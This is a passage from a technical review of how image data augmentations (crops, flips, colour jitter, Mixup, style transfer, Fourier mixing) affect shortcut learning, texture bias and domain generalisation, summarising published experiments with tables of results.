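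A more serious limitation is that the model covers only one way for a shortcut to arise, in which spurious features gain weight by acting as proxies for robust ones. If $\beta_R$ is zero, so that the label doesn't depend on the domain, then $B$ is zero and ordinary training ignores the spurious features. This fits the tumour slides, where a hospital's stain can be a proxy for cancer stage, but not Colored MNIST, where colour is correlated with the label directly.

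### Generic augmentation saves examples, not domains

Real datasets have a limited number of images and domains, so Gao and colleagues simulated both shortages. They kept the dimensions of the example, added 500 noise features, and used each augmentation to make five altered versions of every training example. They then fitted ridge regressions (least-squares models with a penalty on large weights) and tested them on 1,000 new domains.

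With 100,000 examples in total, the results matched the theory. Ordinary training had high error with few domains, and its error fell slowly as domains were added. Generic augmentation did no better than ordinary training, while targeted augmentation did much better. Domain-invariant augmentation had high error regardless of the number of domains.

With 5,000 examples, generic augmentation reduced error in both the training domains and new ones. A model with so few examples can memorise each one by its noise features, and redrawing those features prevents this. However, error still fell only slowly as domains were added, and it stayed well above the error of targeted augmentation until there were about 1,000 domains. Even domain-invariant augmentation beat ordinary training and generic augmentation when both examples and domains were scarce, probably because it also stopped the model from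 memorising examples by their 500 spurious features.

A generic augmentation is a partial substitute for more examples. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, by replacing some of the photographs with altered copies of the rest. As long as at least half of the photographs were originals, a fixed altered copy improved test accuracy nearly as much as a new photograph did. However, the test photographs came from the same source as the training ones. A shifted copy of a camera-trap photograph may be almost as useful as another photograph from that camera, but it provides no information about other cameras.

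This makes a gain from generic augmentation hard to interpret. Better accuracy at new hospitals may only mean that the model memorises less, while it relies on stain colour as much as before. In-domain accuracy doesn't show whether that reliance has fallen either. In the simulations with few domains, targeted augmentation had slightly higher in-domain error than ordinary training, because spurious features help in familiar domains.

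### Augmentation can make a shortcut harder to learn without removing it

In the linear model, an augmentation either randomises a feature completely or leaves it alone. Real augmentations often change a feature only slightly, as the narrow hue changes do on Colored MNIST. Shen and colleagues tested this intermediate case by adding a shortcut to CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs.

The shortcut was a single row of random pixel values added to one colour channel. The row was always at one fixed height in the upper half of cat photographs and at another in the lower half of dog photographs. The share of training photographs that contained the row was varied. None of the test photographs contained it, so a network that had learned only the row could not tell cats from dogs.

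They compared three ways of preparing the 32-by-32-pixel training images:

- no augmentation, with a fixed crop to the central 28 by 28 pixels;
- a random 28-by-28 crop in every pass through the data, which shifts the row and everything else;
- a random shift of the row alone by up to two pixels up or down, followed by the fixed central crop.

The third version isolates the effect on the shortcut, because the cats and dogs themselves look exactly as they do without augmentation.

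In one configuration, the row was at height 9 for cats and 22 for dogs, counting from the top. After shifting and cropping, it was between 5 and 9 for cats and between 18 and 22 for dogs. These ranges are far apart, so the row's position still identified the class every time. Yet shifting the row alone could improve accuracy on the test photographs, and random cropping could improve it further. In another configuration, the original heights were 15 and 16, and the shifted ranges overlapped almost completely. Accuracy then stayed about the same with either augmentation, for nearly every proportion of photographs that contained the row.

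Shen and colleagues explain the first result by how fast a network learns each feature. They analyse a small two-layer network and images made of patches, where one patch contains a true feature and another contains strong random noise. A class can have several true features, such as a left-facing cow and a right-facing cow. The time that the network needs to learn a feature is proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain it. Meanwhile, the network can also memorise individual images by their noise, which takes a time proportional to $n/\sigma_\xi^q$. Here $n$ is the number of images, $\sigma_\xi$ is the strength of the noise, and $q \ge 3$ is a constant of the network. The network therefore learns a feature before it memorises the images only if, roughly,

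$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_\xi^q}{n}.$$

If a feature is too rare, the network memorises the images that contain it instead of learning the feature. Once it fits every training image, the loss is small and the network learns little more. Suppose half of the images contain one common feature and the other half contain various rare ones. The network fits the training data perfectly but does little better than guessing on new images with rare features, so it misclassifies about a quarter of all new images. An augmentation that turns the features into one another, as a flip does with left-facing and right-facing cows, makes them equally common, so the network learns all of them.

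The paper only sketches the argument for shortcuts. How fast the network learns a spurious feature depends on how much more often the feature appears in one class than in the other. In the experiment, shifting the row spread it over five heights, so each height occurred in only a fifth as many images. This probably slowed learning of the shortcut enough for the network to learn more about cats and dogs first. The theorems compare networks when they first fit the training data, so they don't rule out that longer training would change the outcome.

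A generic augmentation could make a network rely less on a shortcut that the augmentation doesn't alter. Flipping a photograph of a cow leaves the grass in place but makes left-facing cows more common in the training data, so the network may rely less on the grass. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* makes a similar argument for augmentations that sometimes delete part of an object. The 2025 paper proves, in a simplified setting, that ordinary training learns only one of two useful features per class, while training with such an augmentation learns both. If one of the two were a shortcut, though, the network would presumably still learn the shortcut along with the core feature.

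Random flips and crops can also make a network rely more on features that merely accompany an object, even as they improve its accuracy on familiar data. In *ModelDiff*, Shah, Park and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained with and without these augmentations on Living17, an image dataset derived from ImageNet. Augmentation raised average test accuracy from 81% to 89%. The researchers then estimated how much each prediction depended on each training image, and looked for groups of test images where the two kinds of network depended on different training images. One group showed spiders on webs. When the researchers added a web to random test images, average confidence in "spider" rose by 15% in the networks trained with augmentation and by only 1% in those trained without it. The augmented networks also relied more on some textures.

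### Networks can treat clean and altered images separately

A network may still use a shortcut even when an augmentation changes it. The network can reach a low training loss on both clean and altered images by learning features that work for both or different features for each. With the coloured digits and their black-and-white copies, it probably learned different features for each.

Piratla and Shankar (2020), in *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, looked for such separate features in networks trained with AugMix, a 2019 augmentation method that applies randomly chosen distortions to an image and blends the results with the original. The variety of distortions and the blending should make it hard for a network to handle altered images as a special case. The paper covers networks for CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs.

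In their first test, they trained a linear classifier to tell clean images from altered ones using a network's internal representation. In the last layer before the output, the classifier was right 50% to 55% of the time, close to guessing. One layer earlier, it was right 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the network and dataset. They infer that the networks process clean and altered images separately until almost the end. But information can be present in a layer without affecting the prediction, and the last-layer result suggests that much of the information distinguishing clean from altered images disappears before the network chooses a class.

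The second test examined the prediction itself. Using the last layer's representation, they fitted one classifier of the image's content to clean images and another to altered images, and then split the weights of both into a shared part $w_c$ and a specific part $w_s$:

$$w_{\text{clean}} = w_c + \gamma_{\text{clean}} w_s, \qquad w_{\text{aug}} = w_c + \gamma_{\text{aug}} w_s.$$

The two parts are orthogonal, and the coefficients $\gamma_{\text{clean}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{aug}}$ set how much of the specific part each classifier uses. The specific part was 0.2 to 0.6 times the size of the shared part. It would have been close to zero if the network had learned only features that predict the class equally well in both kinds of image.

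It is less clear that this harms robustness. When Piratla and Shankar removed the specific part from the trained networks, error on corrupted images rose. They also compared two networks trained on the same dataset, and the one with the larger specific part had lower error on corrupted images. They suggest that discouraging specific features during training might work better than removing them afterwards.

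Their third test directly measured the networks' accuracy on distortions used in training. AugMix has a severity scale from 0 to 10, with a training default of 3.

| Test images | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.6 | 71.2 |
| Severity 3, blended with the original | 91.8 | 69.9 |
| Severity 3, not blended | 88.9 | 65.4 |
| Severity 5, blended with the original | 90.1 | 66.8 |
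| Severity 5, not blended | 87.0 | 61.4 |

The networks classified blended images at the training severity almost as well as clean ones. Without the blending, the same distortions lowered accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.8 on CIFAR-100. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because a strong distortion can destroy details that any classifier would need. Still, the networks remained somewhat sensitive even to distortions used throughout training.

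Other work agrees that augmentation produces some invariance, but less than its users might expect. *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) compared networks trained on CIFAR-10 with and without a given augmentation. In all but the first one or two layers, the features of the network trained with it changed less when an image was altered in that way. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) used a stricter baseline, the raw pixels, and found that the representations of a network trained with augmentation were no more invariant than the pixels. The two findings are compatible because a network trained with augmentation can be less sensitive than one trained without it and still be as sensitive as the pixels.

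The invariance may also be limited to images like those in training. In further experiments on CIFAR-10, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) tested whether networks trained on shifted images had learned to ignore shifts in general. The networks became less sensitive to shifts mostly in images prepared like the training images. For images resized and placed on a black background, for instance, they needed training examples of that kind as well as the usual augmentation. A network that has learned to ignore stain changes in slides from three hospitals might therefore still respond to them in slides from a fourth, if those slides look different in other ways.

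One remedy is to add a term to the training loss that penalises differences between the representations of altered versions of the same image. When *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* did this, the representations became more invariant from layer to layer, except at the output layer. The penalty did not reduce ordinary test accuracy, which was 92.2% with it and 91.5% without. A similar penalty can have a much larger effect when a shortcut stops working, as it did for the coloured digits with black-and-white copies.

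## Which shortcuts do crops, flips, colour changes and image mixing remove?

Most standard augmentations apply the same change to the whole image, without any information about which pixels show the object. Flipping a photograph of an animal also flips the background, and shifting the hues recolours both. These augmentations can therefore randomise position, orientation, overall colour and fine texture, but they rarely randomise the background or an object that often appears beside the animal.

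### Flips, rotations and crops

A horizontal flip mirrors the image. Flipping images at random stops a network from relying on a hospital's marker being on the left, although the network can still rely on the marker being there. Flips do harm where left and right matter, as in printed text or in chest X-rays, where the heart normally lies to the left.

Rotating images by a random angle can remove a shortcut such as one camera's tilt. It does little harm on tumour slides but can be harmful where objects are usually upright, as it was on PACS.

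The usual crop selects a random rectangle covering between 8% and 100% of the image and enlarges it to the size the network expects. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes cropping as a way to make a model depend less on an object's position. Cropping also varies the object's apparent size and sometimes cuts out a watermark near the edge. If a small mark lies a tenth of the way in from the two nearest edges of a square image, a square crop with the usual range of sizes would contain it only about 35% of the time. But deleting a shortcut from some images is weaker than randomising it. The mark still predicts the label as well as before in the images where it remains, so the network can use it there and rely on other features in the rest.

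A crop can also remove the labelled object and leave something that usually appears with it. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, give the example of an ImageNet photograph labelled "academic gown". A crop may contain only the mortarboard, but the label stays the same, so the network learns to predict "academic gown" from a mortarboard. This may also be why flips and crops made networks rely more on spider webs in the experiments of Shah and colleagues, who also tested a texture, yellow polka dots. Adding the dots to test images raised average confidence in "salamander" by 14% in networks trained with flips and crops, and by 2% in networks trained without them.

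### Colour jitter, hue shifts and greyscale

Colour jitter randomly changes an image's brightness, contrast and saturation, and often rotates its hues by a small angle. It can randomise the lighting, a camera's colour cast or the overall colour of a drawing. Because it changes every pixel in the same way, it largely preserves the relations between colours. After a hue rotation, a yellow bird and the green leaves behind it are still the same angle apart on the colour wheel, and the leaves keep their shape.

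Greyscale conversion removes hue and saturation altogether, but training programs usually apply it to only some images. The network can keep using colour on the rest, as probably happened with the coloured digits and their black-and-white copies.

Colour can also be a useful feature. For example, it separates many bird species. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on medical images relied especially on colour, so strong colour jitter on such images might remove diagnostic information along with a hospital's characteristic stain.

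### Blur and noise

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each pixel. Both obscure fine detail, so they can weaken shortcuts such as surface texture, the grain of a particular scanner or traces of image compression. Backgrounds, colours and large watermarks remain visible.

The same operations can obscure small structures that matter, such as cell nuclei. Burgert and colleagues measured this trade-off on 800 ImageNet photographs. A blur with a standard deviation of two pixels left 31% of the high-frequency energy, a measure of fine detail. It also damaged outlines. A score for how well brightness gradients matched the original image fell from 1 to 0.58. A bilateral filter, which is designed to smooth surfaces while keeping edges sharp, left 49% of the high-frequency energy, and the gradient score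 was 0.86.

Changing one feature can also affect how well a network copes with others. To measure this, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had people compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical photographs of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors, such as pose, colour or texture, made the photograph different. The researchers then trained ResNet-50 networks with augmentations of varying strength and calculated an error ratio for each factor:

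$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{\text{error rate on photographs that differ in this factor}}{\text{error rate on all photographs}}.$$

Stronger crops lowered the ratio for unusual poses and partly visible objects but raised it for unusual subcategories, such as a rare breed. Colour jitter lowered it for colour and brightness, and blur lowered it for texture and subcategory, but both raised it for pose. A higher ratio for a factor doesn't necessarily mean more errors, since the ratio also rises when accuracy improves less for that factor than overall. All the photographs come from ImageNet, so the results don't measure accuracy in a new domain.

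### Cutout, Mixup and CutMix

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) introduced cutout, which covers a random square of the image with a uniform colour. Like cropping, it hides a watermark only some of the time. If the square covers the animal instead, the model has only the background to predict the label from.

Mixup blends two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

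$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This does not break the link between a shortcut and the label. Suppose a shortcut $s$, such as the image's average colour, predicts the label through $y = as$. The blended image has average colour $\tilde s = \lambda s_i + (1-\lambda)s_j$, and so $\tilde y = a\tilde s$. Colour predicts the blended labels exactly as well as it predicted the originals.

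CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between the two classes by area. If waterbirds usually appear on water, the proportion of the image showing water predicts the "waterbird" share of the label well. A rectangle cut from a waterbird image may contain water but no bird and still count towards "waterbird", which could strengthen the shortcut.

Mixing images can weaken a shortcut if it uses pairs chosen to break it. For example, blending a waterbird on water with a waterbird on land changes the background but not the label. Standard Mixup and CutMix choose pairs at random instead.

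### RandAugment, AutoAugment and AugMix

The popular bundles draw from similar lists of operations. Geometric operations shear, shift or rotate the image. Others change its colour or contrast, for example by reducing the number of distinct colour values (posterising), inverting the brightest pixels (solarising) or evening out the distribution of brightness (equalising).

The bundles differ mainly in how they select operations. AutoAugment uses reinforcement learning to search for a good combination, which can take thousands of GPU hours. RandAugment picks operations at random, and the user sets only how many to apply and how strongly. TrivialAugment needs no tuning because it applies one random operation at a random strength. AugMix, which Piratla and Shankar studied, blends several distorted versions of an image with the original.

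Combining operations makes the changes more varied, but no combination will replace the background unless one of its operations does. Consistent with this, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that networks trained with methods such as AutoAugment and CutMix did not do significantly better on individual factors such as pose, texture or background than other networks of similar overall accuracy.

The table lists the expected effect of each operation, judged mainly by how it changes the pixels. "Weaken" means that some of the shortcut remains usable, as it does when the operation's range is narrow or the deletion is partial.

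| Augmentation | Shortcuts it can weaken | Shortcuts it leaves | Useful features it can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | left or right position | background, companion objects, watermarks, scanner traces | text, left-right anatomy |
| Rotation | camera tilt | background, companion objects, colour | upright posture |
| Random crop | position, size, some marks near edges | companion objects, colour, texture | whole outlines, small objects |
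| Colour jitter, hue shift | lighting, colour cast | background layout, companion objects, shape of watermarks | colour of a species or tissue |
| Greyscale | hue | background layout, texture, watermarks | colour of a species or tissue |
| Blur, noise | fine texture, scanner grain | background, colour, large watermarks | small structures, sharp edges |
| Cutout | local marks, some of the time | overall colour, scanner traces, most of the background | small objects |
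| Mixup, CutMix | none reliably | background, companion objects, colour | clear or complete outlines |
| RandAugment, AutoAugment, AugMix | position, tilt, overall colour or contrast | background, companion objects, most watermarks | colour, upright posture |

### Why random crops increase texture bias

A network has a texture bias if it tends to classify by surface texture when texture and shape disagree. The standard test uses images that Geirhos and colleagues made in 2018 by style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. One image might show the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. The set contains 1,280 images, according to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), built from 160 pictures that supply shapes and 48 that supply textures. If a network names the shape's class $n_s$ times and the texture's class $n_t$ times,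 its shape bias is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}.$$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet on 1,200 images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. The network classified 11.7% of the images by shape and 48.4% by texture. Its shape bias is 19.5%, which is the share of shape answers after excluding those that match neither class.

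Convolutional networks do not seem to have trouble learning shape. When trained on pictures of large letters made up of small copies of another letter, they learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The cause of their texture bias therefore seemed to lie in the training images. Random cropping was one possible cause, because a crop often cuts through an animal's outline, but almost any piece of the animal shows its fur.

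To test this, they trained four kinds of network with either random crops or a fixed central crop. Shape bias was lower with random crops in all four. ResNet-50's was 19.5% with random crops and 28.4% with central ones, and AlexNet's was 28.2% and 37.5%. Texture bias also fell as the minimum size of the random crops increased. However, ResNet-50 was more accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs with random crops (76.6%) than with central ones (70.7%).

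Changes to the image's appearance had the opposite effect. When each was applied to half of the training images, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 30.7% with Gaussian noise, 25.8% with colour distortion and 25.2% with blur. Cutout raised it only to 21.4%, and rotation by quarter turns made no difference. Hermann and colleagues then added the useful changes one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

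| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias (%) | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Accuracy on sketches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips | 19.5 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| + colour distortion | 25.8 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| + blur | 30.7 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| + noise | 36.1 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| + changes to 75% of images instead of 50% | 55.2 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| + three times as much training | 62.2 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

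The last two networks classified images by shape more often than by texture. But the one with a shape bias of 55.2% classified only a third of the images by shape, because many of its answers matched neither the shape nor the texture.

The sketches are a better test of domain generalization because they are a new style with hardly any texture. Colour distortion alone accounts for most of the accuracy gain on sketches. The last two steps raised shape bias by 13.5 percentage points but didn't improve accuracy on sketches. A higher shape bias is therefore not reliable evidence that a network will do better in a new domain.

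### Newer measurements of texture bias

These results are for networks and training recipes from 2019, and researchers have since questioned the test itself. Burgert and colleagues point out that the texture in the test images fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over shape. The textures also contain recognisable pieces of outline. Participants in the original test answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also criticises the images for not fully separating shape from texture.

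Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information at a time, rather than making texture and shape conflict, and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a bilateral filter. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into a grid of squares and shuffled them, using 3-by-3 to break up the overall outline and 6-by-6 to break up smaller parts. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy without the texture and 83% after the coarse shuffle, but only 28% after the fine shuffle, compared with 76% for people.

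A network that relied only on texture, such as fur or feathers, should cope well with shuffled squares, so the fall to 28% is good evidence that the network also needed local shape, such as an ear or a paw. The 80% with the filter is weaker evidence against texture bias, because the filter was a less severe test than the fine shuffle. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about half of the texture, while the fine shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape.

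Training mattered here too. The same architecture kept 62% of its accuracy after the fine shuffle when trained with a modern recipe, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65%. The modern recipe combined stronger augmentation with more regularisation and longer training, so the improvement can't be credited to augmentation alone.

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from real photographs. They recorded which objects a network predicted for images containing only texture, and used the results to assign a texture to each ImageNet photograph. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture for their class and those with a different texture. Over 90% of the photographs in a collection that networks confidently misclassify had an unusual texture for their class.

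The method is partly circular, though, because it assigns a texture to a photograph by comparing the network's output on the photograph with its outputs on textures. If a network misclassifies a photograph as a honeycomb, the method will probably assign it a honeycomb-like texture, whatever caused the error. People choosing among four textures agreed with the method 61% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but too low to rule out this problem.

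Burgert and colleagues also found that models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images on texture. An augmentation that suppresses texture may therefore remove a shortcut from animal photographs but a core feature from satellite images.

### How strong should an augmentation be?

A weak augmentation, such as a narrow hue shift, may leave a shortcut readable, while a strong one may make the object unrecognisable. To get the benefit of strong augmentations without this damage, Aminbeidokhti, Guerrero Peña and colleagues widened the range of TrivialAugment's operations and had the training program discard results that looked harmful (*Domain Generalization by Rejecting Extreme Augmentations*, 2024).

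For each training image, the program makes a weak version, with a flip, a crop and slight colour jitter, and a strong version, with a further random operation. It scores both using two copies of the network. The "student" is the network in its current state. The "teacher" is a running average of the student's past weights, so it changes more slowly. The score of an altered image $\tilde x$ is

$$R(\tilde x) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{student}}(\tilde x) - \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}}(\tilde x),$$

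where each $L$ is the loss of that copy on the image. A high student loss suggests that the image offers something new to learn, and a high teacher loss suggests that the alteration has destroyed its meaning. The program trains on the strong version if it scores at least as high as the weak one. In one variant the two copies predict the class, and in another they predict the domain.

They tested the method on five datasets, holding out each domain in turn. The camera-trap results are based on Beery and colleagues' photographs from four sites.

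| Augmentation | Average accuracy in new domains (%) | Camera traps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 64.2 | 47.8 |
| RandAugment | 64.3 | 44.7 |
| TrivialAugment | 64.7 | 47.8 |
| AutoAugment | 64.9 | 48.0 |
| TrivialAugment, wider range | 65.0 | 48.3 |
| Wider range with rejection (class version) | 65.2 | 49.3 |
| The same, using the teacher as final model | 67.0 | 51.1 |

Rejection added only 0.2 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from using the teacher, whose weights are averaged, as the final model, and weight averaging often improves robustness even without rejection. In the training domains, however, the wider range had lowered average accuracy from 84.4% to 84.0%, and rejection raised it to 84.5%.

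The scoring rule doesn't measure whether an alteration removes a shortcut. When student and teacher have the same loss $L$, the score becomes $(1-2\lambda)L$, so the program selects the version with the higher loss when $\lambda = 0.2$ and the one with the lower loss when $\lambda = 0.8$. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues chose among 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 by accuracy on validation images from the training domains. If a network relies on colour, randomising an image's colour will raise the loss of both student and teacher, so a high $\lambda$ could reject the alterations that would have removed the shortcut.

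An alternative that rewards images for confusing a domain classifier but not an object classifier scored 81.8% on PACS, compared with 86.1% for either of the main variants. The researchers attribute the lower score to the difference in difficulty between the two tasks, which made the two losses hard to balance.

### Can random augmentations interfere with each other?

Even if every altered image is still recognisable, the alterations may conflict during training. Cho and Chunara (2025), in *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, argue that two versions of an image can push the network's weights in opposite directions, so that learning from one partly undoes learning from the other. If an alteration adds $\delta$ to the image $x$, the gradient that updates the weights becomes approximately

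$$g_{T(x)} \approx g_x + M\delta,$$

where $g_x$ is the gradient for the original image and $M$ describes how the gradient changes with the pixels. More varied alterations make $M\delta$ vary more, so the gradients tend to agree less.

In a demonstration with handwritten digits, a network trained on digits rotated 45° clockwise was then retrained on digits at another angle. Its accuracy on the first set was 92.1% when the two angles differed by 30°, 53.2% when they differed by 60°, and 25.2% when they differed by 90°. The share of weights that the two sets pushed in opposite directions was 26% when the angles were the same and 34% when they differed by 90°.

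This shows that the network can forget one rotation while it learns another. The problem is smaller in ordinary training, which mixes all the rotations throughout.

To remedy this, they save a copy of the weights at regular intervals. Later, they replace each of the 80% of weights that have changed most since the last copy with the average of its old and new values. They also tried storing altered images and showing them to the network again. The table gives average accuracy in new domains after training on one domain. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs.

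| Dataset | ERM (%) | RandAugment (%) | RandAugment + stored images (%) | RandAugment + averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 46.4 | 49.5 | 52.2 | 58.4 |
| Office-Home | 53.9 | 50.0 | 52.0 | 59.5 |
| VLCS | 76.9 | 72.4 | 73.8 | 78.2 |
| Camera traps | 20.6 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 26.1 |

RandAugment alone was worse than ERM on two of the four datasets. The PACS average also combines gains and losses. After training on photographs, RandAugment raised accuracy on sketches from 42.0% to 57.5% but lowered it on art paintings from 54.4% to 49.1%. Forgetting could explain this, or the operations may have damaged colours and details that are useful in paintings but absent from sketches.

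The gains from stored images support forgetting as the explanation, since replaying old examples is a standard way to prevent it. The gains from averaged weights are larger but harder to interpret, because averaging may improve accuracy in new domains whether or not the augmentations had interfered with each other. The same problem applies to the work of Aminbeidokhti and colleagues.

### Better average accuracy can hide harm to particular classes

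An augmentation can also help most classes but hurt a few. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet at each of several crop strengths (*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, 2022). Stronger crops raised average accuracy, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos found that random crops lowered accuracy on about 12% of ImageNet classes (*Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, 2021).

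Balestriero and colleagues suggest that the same crop preserves the label for only some classes. When they showed cropped images to trained networks, some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. If a crop doesn't preserve the label, a network that fits the cropped images perfectly must learn some wrong answers. This can't fully explain why cropping harms some classes, because weight decay, a penalty on large weights that doesn't alter any image, also harmed some classes.

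Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images from the classes where cropping had reduced accuracy, but accuracy on those classes fell just as much.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain why with the example of cars and wheels. A strong crop of a car photograph may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network starts to classify wheels as cars. Leaving the "wheel" photographs uncropped doesn't help, because the misleading images come from the "car" class. It may even worsen the confusion, since close-ups then come mostly from the "car" class.

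They also found that earlier work had overstated the harm. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects or fit several labels, but the original annotations allow only one. For the 50 classes that strong crops harmed most, average accuracy fell by 5 percentage points under the original labels but by only 1 point when any correct label counted. By this second measure, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest crops, though 37 of the 1,000 classes still lost more than 4 points.

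In the classes most affected by strong crops, about 53% of the confusions that the crops made worse were between similar objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, 16% between nearly identical labels, and 10% between unrelated objects, such as a bath towel and a pillow. Kirichenko and colleagues found that mixing images with Mixup could also increase confusion between related classes in CIFAR-100. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examined such effects across mixing methods.

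Kirichenko and colleagues therefore changed the crops for the classes that the network had begun to assign to the wrong images, such as "car", instead of the classes it had stopped recognising. They adjusted 50 classes, choosing for each the crop strength that gave the fewest mistakes, counting both images wrongly given that label and images of the class that the network missed. Average accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, while overall accuracy barely changed (76.8% to 76.7%). Removing crops from the harmed classes, as Balestriero and colleagues had done, lowered their accuracy to 43.0%.

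The adjustment relies on mistakes in validation images, so it can miss a shortcut that still works there. If nearly everyone in an academic gown also wears a mortarboard, a network that recognises only the mortarboard makes few mistakes on ImageNet. It would fail on photographs from a university where graduates wear the gown without the hat.

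## Do style transfer and frequency mixing remove texture and style shortcuts?

Blur and colour jitter degrade or shift an image's existing textures and colours. Style transfer, frequency mixing and random convolution replace them with new ones and are designed to keep the outlines. Researchers developed these methods to counter shortcuts such as an artist's brushwork, a video game's rendering or the look of one camera.

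### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the idea well known in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, the source of the cue-conflict images with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin. To test whether a network would learn shape if texture stopped predicting the label, they created Stylized-ImageNet by redrawing every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting from a collection of 79,434. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

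They also used BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, to test how much local information stylisation removes. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet trained on ordinary photographs put the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of them, while one trained on stylised images did so for only 10.0% of stylised images. The same measure fell much less for a full ResNet-50, from 92.9% to 79.0%. Stylisation therefore makes small patches nearly useless for identifying the class. Since a small patch can contain a piece of outline as well as texture, the test can't show how much of the drop comes from losing each.

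Training on stylised images alone lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image gave 74.6%, and a final round of training on ordinary photographs raised this to 76.7%.

### How style transfer works

Geirhos and colleagues used a fast method called adaptive instance normalization (AdaIN), which Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, had introduced a year earlier. It redraws a content image, such as a photograph, in the style of another image:

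1. The first layers of VGG-19, a network trained to classify photographs, turn both images into feature maps. Each map, or channel, records how strongly one pattern appears at each position. One channel might respond to a certain kind of brushstroke.
2. For each channel, the program calculates the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over all positions, separately for the two images.
3. It rescales each channel of the content image so that its mean and standard deviation match those of the style image.
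4. A second network, the decoder, turns the rescaled channels back into a picture.

With $x$ for the content features and $y$ for the style features, the third step is

$$\text{AdaIN}(x, y) = \sigma(y)\,\frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \mu(y).$$

If a channel has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four positions, and the same channel of the painting has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, the new values are 8, 8, 12 and 12. The channel is much more active everywhere, but it is still weaker in the first two positions than in the last two, so the layout of the scene survives.

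Huang and Belongie trained the decoder on about 80,000 photographs and as many paintings. One term of its loss penalises output pictures whose features differ from the rescaled ones, and another penalises those whose channel means and standard deviations differ from the painting's.

### How frequency mixing works

A Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves of different widths and directions. For an image $x$ with $H$ rows, numbered by $m$, and $W$ columns, numbered by $n$,

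$$\mathcal{F}(x)(u,v) = \sum_{m,n} x(m,n)\, e^{-j2\pi\left(\frac{um}{H} + \frac{vn}{W}\right)}.$$

Each result is a complex number. Its size is the amplitude $\mathcal{A}(x)(u,v)$, the strength of the wave, and its angle is the phase $\mathcal{P}(x)(u,v)$, which sets where the crests fall. Edges appear where the crests of many waves line up, so phase strongly influences outlines.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, mix the amplitudes of two training images $x$ and $x'$, which may come from different domains, and keep the phase of the first:

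$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{A}(x) + \lambda\,\mathcal{A}(x'), \qquad \hat x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left[\hat{\mathcal{A}}\, e^{\,j\mathcal{P}(x)}\right].$$

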